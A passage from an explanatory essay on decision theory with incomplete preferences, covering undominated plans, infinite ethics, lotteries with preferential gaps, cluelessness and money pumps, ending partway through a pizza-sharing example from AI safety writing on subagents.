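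The chance that two plans are comparable falls more slowly as the plans get longer if a surplus in some years can make up for a shortfall in others. Suppose the graduate is sure that early income is worth at least as much as later income, but has no idea how much more. One plan is then at least as good as another under every weighting that fits this view if its running total never falls behind, so an early surplus can cover a later shortfall but not the reverse. By a classical result on random walks, the chance that two plans of *T* years are comparable is about 2/√(π*T*), which is roughly 35 per cent for ten years and 18 per cent for forty.

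A choice can be settled even when few pairs of options are comparable. Suppose the graduate picks one of two jobs each year and the pick affects only that year's income. Two different ten-year plans chosen at random are comparable just 11 per cent of the time, even though they usually share some jobs. But taking the better-paid job every year earns at least as much in each year as any other plan, so only that plan is undominated. More plans can be undominated when a choice affects later years, as when a year of study lowers income now and raises it afterwards. In the extreme case, each of the 2^*T* sequences of choices leads to its own unrelated series of incomes. The number of criteria, *T*, then exceeds the previous section's threshold of ln(2^*T*), or about 0.69*T*. About three quarters of the plans are undominated with ten decisions, and nearly all are with many more decisions.

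### Counting undominated plans

When payoffs add up over time, plans that share decisions have related totals, so the counts for independent options no longer apply. Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, works through the knapsack problem, in which each of *T* decisions is whether to pack an item. Suppose a hiker wants a bag with more value and less weight, and can pack a water filter (value 3, weight 1 kg), a sleeping bag (4, 3 kg), a tent (5, 4 kg) and an iron pan (2, 5 kg). Eight of the sixteen possible bags are undominated:

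| Packed | Value | Weight (kg) | Value minus weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sleeping bag | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Filter, sleeping bag | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Filter, tent | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sleeping bag, tent | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Filter, sleeping bag, tent | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| All four | 14 | 13 | 1 |

The hiker can find these bags by considering one item at a time, a method that Nemhauser and Ullmann published in 1969. At each stage, the hiker copies the list of undominated bags, adds the new item to every bag in the copy, merges the two lists and strikes out any bag that is now dominated. A bag holding only the tent is struck out because the filter and sleeping bag together weigh the same and are worth more. The hiker never has to reconsider a dominated bag, because it stays dominated when the same items are added to both it and the bag that dominates it. Of the bags left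 at the end, only the one holding every item includes the pan.

If the hiker later decides that each kilogram cancels one point of value, the last column gives the final scores. The best bag scores 4, the undominated bags average 2, and all sixteen bags average 0.5. The empty bag is always undominated because every other bag is heavier, so a hiker who picks arbitrarily among undominated bags can end up with none of the available value.

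In the worst case, the hiker can't rule out any bag. In Röglin's example, the items have values of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and weights equal to their values. Every combination has a different total, and a more valuable bag is always heavier, so all 2^*T* bags are undominated. Ten items give 1,024 bags, and fifty give more than 10¹⁵. A network can also have exponentially many undominated routes when the traveller cares about both time and cost.

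An agent that can overlook small differences has a much shorter list. In the doubling example, keeping one bag for each 1 per cent band of total value leaves at most about 3,500 bags for fifty items, and every other bag is within 1 per cent of one of these on both criteria. Röglin cites a general result by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that the length of the shortened list is polynomial in the size of the problem, although it still grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

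### What slight noise changes

The doubling example depends on exact numbers. Smoothed analysis adds random noise to a problem designed by an adversary. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why some algorithms do better in practice than in the worst case, and René Beier and Berthold Vöcking applied it to the knapsack problem.

In Röglin's version, the adversary sets the values exactly but can only choose an interval of length 1/φ, somewhere between 0 and 1, for each weight. Chance then picks the weight evenly from that interval, independently of the others. The expected number of undominated bags is at most

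*T*²φ + 1.

With φ = 100, the adversary controls each weight to within a hundredth of the maximum. The bound is then 40,001 for twenty items, or about 4 per cent of all bags, and 250,001 for fifty items, out of more than 10¹⁵ bags. Below fifteen items the bound is useless because it exceeds the number of bags. The doubling example fails under this noise because, if the heaviest item weighs 1, only the seven heaviest weigh more than a hundredth, and the noise obscures the doubling pattern among the rest.

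The proof divides the possible total weights, from 0 to *T*, into slices of width ε, so thin that two undominated bags almost never share one. For each slice, the winner is the most valuable bag that weighs no more than the slice's lower edge, and the challenger is the lightest bag worth more than the winner. The slice contains an undominated bag exactly when the challenger's weight falls inside it. The challenger is heavier than the winner, so it contains some item that the winner lacks. Once the weights of all other items are fixed, both bags are determined, and the challenger's weight falls in the slice only if this item's weight falls in one particular interval of width ε, which has probability at most φε. Any of the *T* items could be the one the winner lacks, so the slice contains an undominated bag with probability at most *T*φε. Summing over the *T*/ε slices gives *T*²φ, and the empty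 bag adds 1.

A bound of the same order holds even if some combinations of decisions are impossible and one of the two criteria is an arbitrary function of the plan, as long as the other criterion is a noisy sum. This covers many plans in which decisions interact, including routes through a road network.

Further criteria raise the power of *T*. Röglin and Teng proved the first polynomial bound for more than two criteria, but for four criteria it grew roughly like *T*⁹⁷. Moitra and O'Donnell (2010), in *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts*, cut this to *T*⁶. With one arbitrary criterion and *d* noisy sums, they bound the expected number of undominated plans by

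2 × (4φ*d*)^(*d*(*d* + 1)/2) × *T*^(2*d*).

*Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization* (Brunsch and Röglin, 2011) reduced the dependence on φ to φ^*d*, though according to Röglin's later survey this requires noise with a single peak. The paper also showed that the count stays polynomial when some decisions don't affect some criteria, as when only certain roads have tolls. Lower bounds in Röglin's survey confirm that the power of *T* must rise with the number of criteria.

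Polynomial growth is therefore reassuring only when there are few criteria. Even with φ = 1, the most noise the model allows, Moitra and O'Donnell's bound falls below the total number of plans only once there are about 30 decisions with three criteria, or about 390 with ten. The bound doesn't help an agent that compares plans step by step, because the number of criteria then grows with *T* and the bound grows faster than 2^*T*.

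Moitra and O'Donnell compare their bound with the number of undominated options on a menu of 2^*T* independent random options. That number grows like *T*^*d*, and their bound is roughly its square. For two criteria, no bound that grows more slowly can hold, because Beier and Vöcking found knapsack problems with on the order of *T*² undominated bags even when the noise was greatest.

Real plans can be much easier to narrow down than any of these bounds suggest. Röglin describes an experiment that compared connections in the German railways' daily timetable on travel time, fare and number of changes. No pair of stations had more than eight undominated connections. Röglin suggests that the criteria are correlated, which fits the effect of correlation on ordinary menus.

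### Infinite streams of utility

As *T* grows without limit, the chance that one plan is at least as good as another at every step falls to zero. Comparing totals is no longer a safe alternative, because a sum over infinitely many steps may not exist. Economists have studied this problem as one of fairness between generations.

In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) argued that any impartial strict preference over endless futures leaves almost all pairs of futures unranked. Zame represents each future as a utility stream, an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each generation. Impartiality, the main premise, requires a ranking to stay the same when any finite number of generations swap places. "Almost all" means all but a set of probability zero when the utilities of every generation in both streams are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and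 1. "Unranked" means not strictly ranked, so it includes indifference as well as incomparability.

The argument works if "stream *x* is preferred to stream *y*" has a well-defined probability. Swapping finitely many generations never changes whether *x* is preferred, so this probability is zero or one by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law. By symmetry, "*y* is preferred to *x*" has the same probability. The two events cannot both occur, so each has probability zero.

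The overtaking rule prefers *x* to *y* if *x*'s running total eventually pulls ahead of *y*'s and stays ahead. For two random streams, the difference between the running totals is a random walk, which changes sign infinitely often with probability one, so the rule prefers neither stream. Comparing long-run averages also favors neither, since both averages tend to 0.5.

But Zame stated the theorem for all impartial preferences, including those for which the probability is undefined, and in that form it is false. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*. They group together all streams that are finite rearrangements of one another, and rank one group above another if some stream in the first is at least as good for every generation as some stream in the second, and better for at least one. By Szpilrajn's theorem, this ranking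 can be extended to a complete one without adding ties. The complete ranking is impartial and respects the strong Pareto principle, which says that one stream is better than another if it is better for some generation and worse for none. It strictly ranks almost all pairs, because its only ties are between rearrangements. So impartiality alone doesn't make gaps pervasive.

An agent could not use this ranking because nobody can write it down. Greinecker and Nielsen confirm Zame's other theorems, which show that no complete, transitive and impartial ranking of these streams that respects even a weak Pareto principle has well-defined probabilities. Proving that such a ranking exists requires a strong form of the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory used to prove that objects exist without constructing them. Nobody can prove that any explicitly defined ranking meets all these conditions.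 Usable rules such as overtaking do have well-defined probabilities, so by the zero–one argument they leave almost all pairs unranked.

The phrase "almost all" is a weaker guide to real choices than it sounds. Two random streams are statistically alike and have the same long-run average. But suppose a policy raises the range of each generation's utility from 0–1 to 0.1–1. Overtaking and long-run averages would both rank the policy higher with probability one. Such pairs have probability zero under Zame's measure, but an agent choosing between policies may face them often.

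Another reply is to restrict the utilities a generation can have. Zame points out that a trivial ranking works if each generation's utility must be 0 or 1 and a stream has to be ranked higher only when every generation gains. This ranking puts the stream of all ones first and ties everything else. If a gain for one generation has to count, the restriction doesn't help.

Economists have looked for conditions between these. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) considers rankings that must count a change as an improvement when all but a vanishing share of generations gain. Such a ranking has an explicit formula exactly when utility has finitely many possible levels. Having finitely many levels helps because a gain for nearly every generation then raises the long-run average by at least the smallest step between levels. With a continuum of levels,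 the gains can shrink towards zero and leave the average unchanged. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) studies rankings that must count a change as an improvement when all but finitely many generations gain, and proves that an explicit one exists only if some formula can represent such a ranking by giving every stream a number.

Ranking by long-run averages removes the gaps, but it has serious drawbacks. It treats almost all random pairs as ties, and it gives no weight to benefits that stop after the next million generations.

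### Worlds with infinitely many people

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that most pairs of worlds with infinitely many people are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. This is stronger than Zame's conclusion because it excludes ties. The argument has four premises:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one world and none are worse off, that world is better.
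- Transitivity: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- The Permutation Principle: for any pair of worlds, there is another pair exactly like it in which different people fill the same roles.
- Qualitativeness: if two pairs of worlds differ only in who fills which role, the same ranking holds in both.

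Askell's main example has two worlds, Clement and Stormy, each with infinitely many islands and four people on every island. In Clement, three people on each island are happy and one is miserable. In Stormy, one is happy and three are miserable. No one exists in both worlds. Clement seems clearly better.

Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. We can make a copy of Clement in which Stormy's people fill the roles. Half of the people who are happy in Stormy are enough to fill Clement's infinitely many happy roles, because an infinite set can be matched one to one with half of itself. Everyone else from Stormy takes a miserable role. Infinitely many people are worse off in this copy than in Stormy, and nobody is better off, so Stormy is better than the copy by Pareto.

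The next step assigns Stormy's roles to Clement's people. Everyone who is happy in Clement gets a happy role, as do half of those who are miserable there, so this copy of Stormy is better than Clement by Pareto. Since we are supposing that Clement is at least as good as Stormy, Qualitativeness requires the copy of Clement to be at least as good as the copy of Stormy. Stormy is therefore better than the copy of Clement, which is at least as good as the copy of Stormy, which is better than Clement. By transitivity, Stormy is better than Clement, which contradicts the supposition. A similar reassignment rules out Stormy being at least as good as Clement.

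Making any finite number of Stormy's miserable people happy would not make the two worlds comparable, since infinitely many people would remain at each level and the same argument would apply. The correction to Zame's theorem doesn't change this, because Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking is impartial only when finitely many generations swap places, whereas Askell reassigns infinitely many roles at once. Any completion that ranked Clement against Stormy would have to break one of the four premises.

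Askell proves incomparability for several broad classes of worlds. One class consists of pairs of worlds with no people in common, where both worlds have infinitely many people at the same highest level, infinitely many at the same lowest level, and nobody outside that range. The claim that incomparability is ubiquitous rests on an informal argument. Suppose two people each toss a coin in every round of an endless game, and a player wins a round by tossing heads when the other tosses tails. Each player would almost certainly win infinitely many rounds. Pareto ranks two worlds only if one is never worse than the other, which is like a player never losing a round and is even less likely than losing only finitely many. Like Zame's measure, this argument applies to worlds drawn at random, not to the options an agent is likely to face.

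### Dropping a premise

Expansionism, which Frank Arntzenius has defended, violates Pareto. It compares total happiness inside a region that grows steadily through space and time, and ranks one world above another if its total eventually stays higher however the region grows. It therefore ranks Clement above Stormy. But the same infinite population, with everyone exactly as happy as before, could be arranged with three happy people on each island or with one. Expansionism ranks the first arrangement higher, and would still do so if one person were slightly happier in the second, even though Pareto would then rank the second higher. Expansionism also doesn't rank a happy world through which suffering spreads outwards against a miserable world through which happiness spreads outwards. The result depends on whether the region grows faster than the spreading sphere.

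*Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) raises another problem for Pareto, finding that in infinite populations it conflicts with the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better.

Giving up transitivity would allow Clement to be better than Stormy while Stormy is better than the copy of Clement. Larry Temkin has argued that rankings can be intransitive when different criteria matter in different comparisons. Askell replies that the argument instead undermines the original judgement, because once people see what Pareto implies, where the happy people live no longer seems to matter.

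One objection to the Permutation Principle is that some people could not fill certain roles. If someone's parents are essential to who they are, they could not take the place of a person with different parents. Askell answers that the copies need only match the original worlds in ethically relevant respects, which leaves many reassignments possible. Dropping qualitativeness would also avoid the contradiction, but then the ranking of two worlds could depend on which people filled otherwise identical roles.

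An agent that accepts all four premises can still compare many options. Marginal Revolution's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018) objects that someone who receives chocolate ice cream is better off whatever else the universe contains. Pareto implies that giving them the ice cream is better, as long as nobody else is worse off. If two options affect only finitely many people, and the same people exist either way, an agent willing to add up gains and losses can compare them. The gaps that Askell describes arise when the choice makes infinitely many people better off and infinitely many worse off, or changes which infinite population exists. Askell argues that the resulting problems affect decisions even for someone who thinks an infinite universe is very unlikely.

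## How gaps between outcomes spread to uncertain choices

A graduate who accepts a job without knowing whether the firm will survive is choosing a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent with preference gaps between outcomes needs a way to compare lotteries over them, and philosophers and economists disagree about how many pairs of lotteries should also have gaps between them.

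### Averaging on every scale

The most common approach extends unanimity preferences to lotteries. Each of the agent's utility functions gives a lottery an expected value, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent prefers one lottery to another if no function gives the first a lower expected value and at least one gives it a higher one. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. Aumann started this line of research in 1962 by dropping completeness from the standard axioms, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the modern version of the representation theorem in 2004.

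With finitely many outcomes, preferences have this form exactly when they are transitive, continuous and satisfy the independence axiom. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare. Continuity means that a ranking that holds along a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. For infinite sets of outcomes, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a standard continuity condition is enough if the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not if it has uncountably many.

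The ice-cream customer scored pistachio 5 for richness and 1 for freshness, and mint chocolate chip 2 and 4. Suppose vanilla scores 3 and 2, so there is a gap between it and each of the other two. The shop also sells a sealed tub that is equally likely to hold pistachio or mint chocolate chip. The tub's expected scores are 3.5 and 2.5, which beat vanilla's on both measures, so the customer prefers it. The customer would also prefer the tub at any other chance of pistachio between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, there is a gap between the tub and vanilla.

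Uncertainty therefore doesn't make gaps more common under this rule. If *d* utility functions score outcomes independently, the expected values of two random lotteries are also independent across functions, so the share of comparable pairs is still 2^(1 − *d*). But it is strange that the customer prefers the tub to vanilla without preferring either of its possible contents to vanilla.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

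*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) uses preferential gaps to build a puzzle that philosophers call opaque sweetening. *Hard Choices Made Harder* (Doody) illustrates it with a choice between holidays. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for a ski holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. The chooser has a preferential gap between the holidays, and adding a dollar to either would not make the chooser prefer it. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

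| Coin | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ski holiday + $1 | Beach holiday |
| Tails | Beach holiday + $1 | Ski holiday |

One of Hare's two theories, prospectism, allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences. In every completion, the left box is worth the average of the two holidays, and the right box is worth that average plus the value of a dollar. Prospectism therefore requires taking the right box.

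Hare's other theory, deferentialism, lets the chooser take either box. Whichever way the coin fell, the chooser has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Someone who had looked inside could take either, so the uninformed chooser may do the same. Formally, deferentialism lets the chooser use a different completion for each state of the world.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) reject prospectism on similar grounds. They defend Competitiveness, a principle that permits any action whose outcome in every state is no worse than those of the alternatives. They also object that prospectism depends too heavily on even odds. Suppose a die decides the contents, and the ski voucher goes into the right box only on a six. Prospectism then permits either box. But if there were just one box, with or without an extra dollar, everyone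 would take the dollar whatever the odds.

The effect of the odds depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the chooser would need $100 extra to prefer either holiday to the other, so completions can put the ski holiday anywhere from $100 below the beach holiday to $100 above it. If *p* is the chance that the ski voucher is in the right box, the right box is worth more than the left by

(2*p* − 1) × (ski − beach) + $1.

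This is positive in every completion only if *p* is between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. With the die, settling the choice would take an extra $67. If the gap were global, any departure from even odds would leave the choice open. This sensitivity seems reasonable, because uneven odds make the choice between boxes partly a choice between holidays.

Doody shows that no theory that allows gaps can satisfy four conditions together:

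- Two lotteries that offer the same prizes with the same chances are equally good.
- A lottery that turns out better in every state is better.
- If two lotteries are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other.
- An agent need not prefer a lottery that could not turn out better than its rival.

Most of the dispute is about whether to give up the first or the last. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give up the last. They reply to the argument from the better-informed self with a coin toss that gives a holiday plus a dollar on one side and the same holiday alone on the other. Someone choosing which side gets the dollar should be indifferent, even though they know they would not be if they knew how the coin would land. So agents should not always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information.

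Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for taking the dollar. Suppose three equally likely results give a ski holiday, a beach holiday and nothing, in that order. Because a holiday is better than nothing, it shouldn't matter which result gives a particular holiday and which gives nothing. So we can swap the ski holiday with nothing, then nothing with the beach holiday, then the ski holiday with nothing again. The three results now give a beach holiday, a ski holiday and nothing. Each swap left the gamble equally good, so exchanging the two holidays does too. The left box is therefore exactly as good as the right box would be without its dollar, which makes the right box better with the dollar.

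To resist this argument, a defender of Competitiveness has to give up transitivity, care which side of a coin wins a holiday and which wins nothing, or let outcomes that two lotteries share affect how the lotteries compare. These are large concessions to make just to remain free to turn down a dollar.

### Marbles and matchsticks

In the dollar case, every original prize has an improved version. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, gives a case without this feature, in which Mira likes marbles and matchsticks, values further units of each as much as the first, and is neutral about risk. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In Lederman's Hard Game, a coin toss decides which trade she makes.

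The game gains her one marble and one matchstick on average, so the multi-utility rule requires her to prefer it to keeping what she has. But Mira prefers neither trade to what she has, so preferring the game violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second. It would be odd if she couldn't choose between either trade and keeping what she has, but had to accept a coin toss between the two trades.

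Lederman shows that the conflict arises even without assuming that Mira cares only about averages:

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a fair coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks. The same goes for four marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that combines the two tosses. Its results are winning four matchsticks, losing four matchsticks, winning four marbles and losing four marbles.
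3. Add four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that loses marbles. Mira must prefer this improved die to what she has.
4. Two results of the improved die now gain four marbles, and lose either four matchsticks or none. Because Mira is neutral about risk, she can replace them with a sure gain of four marbles and loss of two matchsticks. The other two results reduce in the same way to the reverse trade, which leaves the Hard Game.

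Mira must therefore give up either Negative Dominance or independence. In a companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman proves that a fairly strong theory is consistent with Negative Dominance. On this theory, a lottery is equivalent to its average if all its prizes are comparable with one another. The theory also includes stochastic dominance, which requires preferring any lottery with better chances of better prizes. Lederman remains undecided, because nobody has explained why independence should fail for someone neutral about risk.

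Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance and offer a more familiar case. A job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. A coin toss would replace that package with either $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. Someone who values money and time off linearly could prefer the original package to the toss without preferring it to either of the other packages.

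In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) find a similar conflict in choices that affect several people. Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, even if the artist's life is made slightly better. One coin toss makes one of two people an artist and the other a banker. A second toss makes both of them artists with the improved life, or both of them bankers. Each person has better prospects under the second toss, yet neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability should give up Negative Dominance, especially if they understand a gap as indeterminacy between complete rankings. The second toss could then be better on every ranking, even though the rankings differ on how its outcomes compare with those of the first.

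The rules differ in how many choices they leave open. The last case in the table is a coin toss that wins Mira a hundred matchsticks or loses her one.

| Rule | Box with the dollar | Hard Game | Win 100 matchsticks or lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-utility rule or prospectism | Take it | Play | Play |
| Lederman's theory with Negative Dominance | Take it | Open | Play |
| Deferentialism | Open | Open | Open |

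The deferentialist verdict on the last case is surprising because there is no gap between a hundred more matchsticks and one fewer. Under deferentialism, Mira may value matchsticks at almost nothing in the state where she wins them and at nearly their full weight in the state where she loses one. Deferentialism therefore leaves a choice open even when there are no gaps between its outcomes, and an agent that followed it could turn down almost any risk.

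Negative Dominance restricts preferences much less when lotteries have many prizes and gaps are local. If two lotteries have ten prizes each, there are a hundred pairs to compare, and usually each lottery has at least one prize that is better than some prize in the other, so the principle doesn't rule out preferring either one. It matters most when lotteries have few prizes and when gaps are global. Thornley uses related principles to design agents with no preference between lifespans of different lengths.

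### Gaps that come from beliefs

An agent with a single utility function can still have gaps in its preferences if its beliefs are imprecise. Imprecise probabilities are a set of probability functions that the agent considers compatible with its evidence. For example, it might put the chance of rain between 20 and 80 per cent without favouring any figure in that range.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare two ways of ranking options with a set of probability functions. Truman Bewley's rule ranks one option at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. This rule is transitive but leaves gaps. The opposite rule requires this under only one function, so it leaves no gaps but is not transitive.

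Suppose a family is choosing an outing:

| Outing | Utility if dry | Utility if it rains | Expected utility at 20% rain | Expected utility at 80% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Museum | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Cinema | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No outing is better than another at every probability, so maximality permits all three. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability function in the set. It rules out the cinema because, at any chance of rain, either the picnic or the museum has an expected utility of at least 5.

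The two rules agree whenever there are only two options. With three or more, E-admissibility can rule out an option that would be permissible in a choice between it and any one of the others, which Lederman finds implausible. For example, Mira may keep what she has when only one of the trades is available. When both are available, E-admissibility rules out keeping what she has, because that is not best under any weighting of marbles and matchsticks.

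The difference disappears if the agent can randomise. With finitely many options and criteria, an option is best under no weighting of the criteria exactly when some lottery over the other options beats it on every criterion. A coin toss between the picnic and the museum has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, so it beats the cinema.

Randomising can shorten a long menu dramatically. Suppose the travellers who wanted a hotel both cheap and close to the beach expect their final verdict to be a weighted sum of the two criteria. A classical formula for random points in a triangle implies that the expected number of hotels that are best under some weighting is

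1 + (2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)).

That gives about 6 hotels from a list of a thousand and 11 from a list of a million, far fewer than the 55 and 1,770 that are undominated. But the shorter list still includes the cheapest hotel and the one nearest the beach, so the largest possible loss from an arbitrary pick may be no smaller.

### Narrow ranges and many consequences

With a single uncertain event, gaps from belief are common only if the agent's range of probabilities for that event is wide. Suppose every option has one random payoff if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and the payoffs are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. With a range of 0 to 100 per cent, the agent can rank half of all pairs of options, as with two independent criteria. It can rank 66 per cent if the range is 20 to 80, 87 per cent if it is 40 to 60, and 94 per cent if it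 is 45 to 55.

The agent can rank fewer pairs of options when each option has many consequences. Suppose an option's value is the sum of payoffs from *N* separate events, each with a probability somewhere between 45 and 55 per cent. If each probability can vary independently within its range, the total imprecision grows in proportion to *N*, while the typical difference between two options grows only like √*N*. The agent can then rank about 42 per cent of pairs with a hundred events and 1 per cent with a thousand. Narrowing the range to between 49 and 51 per cent delays this decline, but with ten thousand events the agent can still rank only 11 per cent of pairs.

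Gaps become widespread only when the agent is separately unsure about many consequences and its set of probability functions includes those under which the errors all favour the same option. If every probability is exactly 50 per cent, all pairs are comparable except exact ties, however many events there are. If the probabilities are imprecise but rise and fall together, the share of comparable pairs stays at 94 per cent.

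### Cluelessness

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, makes the strongest case that such gaps are pervasive in practice. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on each wish it grants to a critically ill child. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that for between $757 and $3,197, the Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as preventing a young child's death. On these figures, the price of one wish would buy between two and ten such outcomes. The choice seems easy for a donor who cares only about doing the most good.

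Mogensen argues that the donor need not prefer the malaria charity, because a donation has effects throughout the future, and the later ones may matter far more than the immediate ones. Saving lives with bed nets might raise the future population or lower it, and people disagree about which would be better. Private funding of nets could also affect local politics in ways nobody knows how to measure. Mogensen holds that evidence this poor doesn't justify precise probabilities. If one charity has the higher expected value under some probability functions in the donor's set and the other does under others, maximality and E-admissibility both permit a donation to either.

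The argument needs only one large consequence, and the imprecision about its probability can be small. Suppose a donation is certain to save one life, and might also change the chance of a distant event worth ten billion lives. If the donor can say only that the change lies between minus and plus one in a billion, the expected distant effect lies between losing ten lives and saving ten. The possible loss outweighs the life saved, which leaves a gap between donating and doing nothing. The gap depends on the width of the range multiplied by the stakes, and on whether the range includes both harm and benefit. A range from plus one to plus three in a billion would be just as wide but would clearly favour donating.

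Tyler Cowen and Dale Dorsey have defended versions of the reply that unforeseeable effects cancel out. This reply works when we have no more reason to expect an effect from one action than from the other, as with the effects of a chance meeting on who is born centuries later. But Hilary Greaves, whose work Mogensen builds on, points out that the evidence about population is different. We have specific reasons to expect the population to grow and others to expect it to shrink, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

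Another reply is that a rational agent must have precise probabilities, however poor its evidence. Adam Elga argues for this in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* with an example of two bets. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. If the agent's probability for the claim is the whole range from 30 to 70 per cent, each bet's expected value ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50. Maximality therefore permits the agent to decline each bet on its own, and an agent that declines both gives up a sure $5.

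Elga's argument shows that an agent can do worse by considering the bets separately, but it doesn't show that imprecision is irrational. An agent that compares whole plans won't decline both bets, because it prefers taking both under every probability function. Defenders of imprecision can also reply that a single best guess hides an arbitrary choice. If a forecaster's evidence supports anything from 10 to 40 per cent, settling on 25 per cent makes decisions easier without adding any evidence. When that choice determines whether an action's total effect is positive or negative, the resulting preference is arbitrary too.

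In the theory proposed in Hill (2016), *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, an agent's preferences are indeterminate exactly when its confidence in the relevant beliefs falls short of what the stakes require. Someone might act on a rough guess about the weather when planning a picnic, but want much firmer beliefs before launching a ship. This would protect most everyday decisions from cluelessness, but it would make the problem worse for a donor who counts effects on the whole future, since the stakes are then as high as they could be while confidence is very low.

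How far cluelessness spreads also depends on what the agent values and which options it compares. Cluelessness doesn't affect an agent that cares only about the next few years. Distant effects that two options share cancel out when the agent compares them. If two charities would change the future in the same way, a donor can choose between them by their immediate results.

A donor with gaps between almost all charities could still settle every choice by using one probability function from the set, such as one under which the distant effects cancel. The donor would then always choose the malaria charity over Make-A-Wish. But this doesn't limit the possible loss, because under other functions in the set, the malaria charity could be worse than Make-A-Wish by far more than the value of the lives it saves.

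## Whether an agent with gaps wastes chances or loses its gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of choices, each allowed by its preferences, and still end up with something worse than it could have had. Some writers on decision theory and AI safety conclude that a capable agent would fill in its gaps to avoid this, while others think it only needs to plan ahead.

### Two money pumps

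A money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Ruth Chang suggested one for preferential gaps in 1997. Suppose the ice-cream customer, who has a gap between pistachio and each kind of mint, is offered pistachio for mint chocolate chip and then plain mint for the pistachio. This is called a single-souring money pump, because plain mint is a worsened version of mint chocolate chip. In the single-sweetening pump, the customer starts with plain mint and may swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for mint chocolate chip. Here the mistake is to refuse the first swap, because the customer then keeps plain mint and loses the chance to get mint chocolate chip.

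Neither money pump is forcing, because the agent's preferences allow the loss but don't require it. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is worse off, since a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap around the cycle.

The losses depend on how the customer chooses at a gap. A customer who tosses a coin at every gap ends up with plain mint a quarter of the time in the first pump and half the time in the second. A customer who keeps what they have unless they prefer the alternative is safe in the first pump but always ends up with plain mint in the second.

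A longer series of swaps can lose more money. Suppose a holidaymaker would prefer either a ski holiday or a beach holiday to the other only if it came with an extra $100. A travel agent offers, a hundred times in a row, to swap the current holiday for the other kind with $90 less. Someone who tosses a coin each time accepts about fifty offers and loses about $4,500. If each offer instead adds $90, someone who always keeps the current holiday misses out on $9,000. The depth of a local gap limits the loss on each swap but not the total. With a global gap, even a single swap could lose any amount.

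### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to close them. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, using financial markets as an example. A market of traders who each have a utility function can be impossible to exploit even if the market itself has none. Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that this argument overlooked the contracts traders can sign with one another.

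In their example, John and David share a pizza. A few times, someone offers to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and either of them can veto the exchange. As a pair, they therefore have unanimity preferences, with gaps between anchovy and mushroom and between anchovy and pepperoni.

The first two columns of figures below come from Wentworth and Lorell. The last two follow from assuming that the pair start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings.

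| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Final chance with vetoes | Final chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

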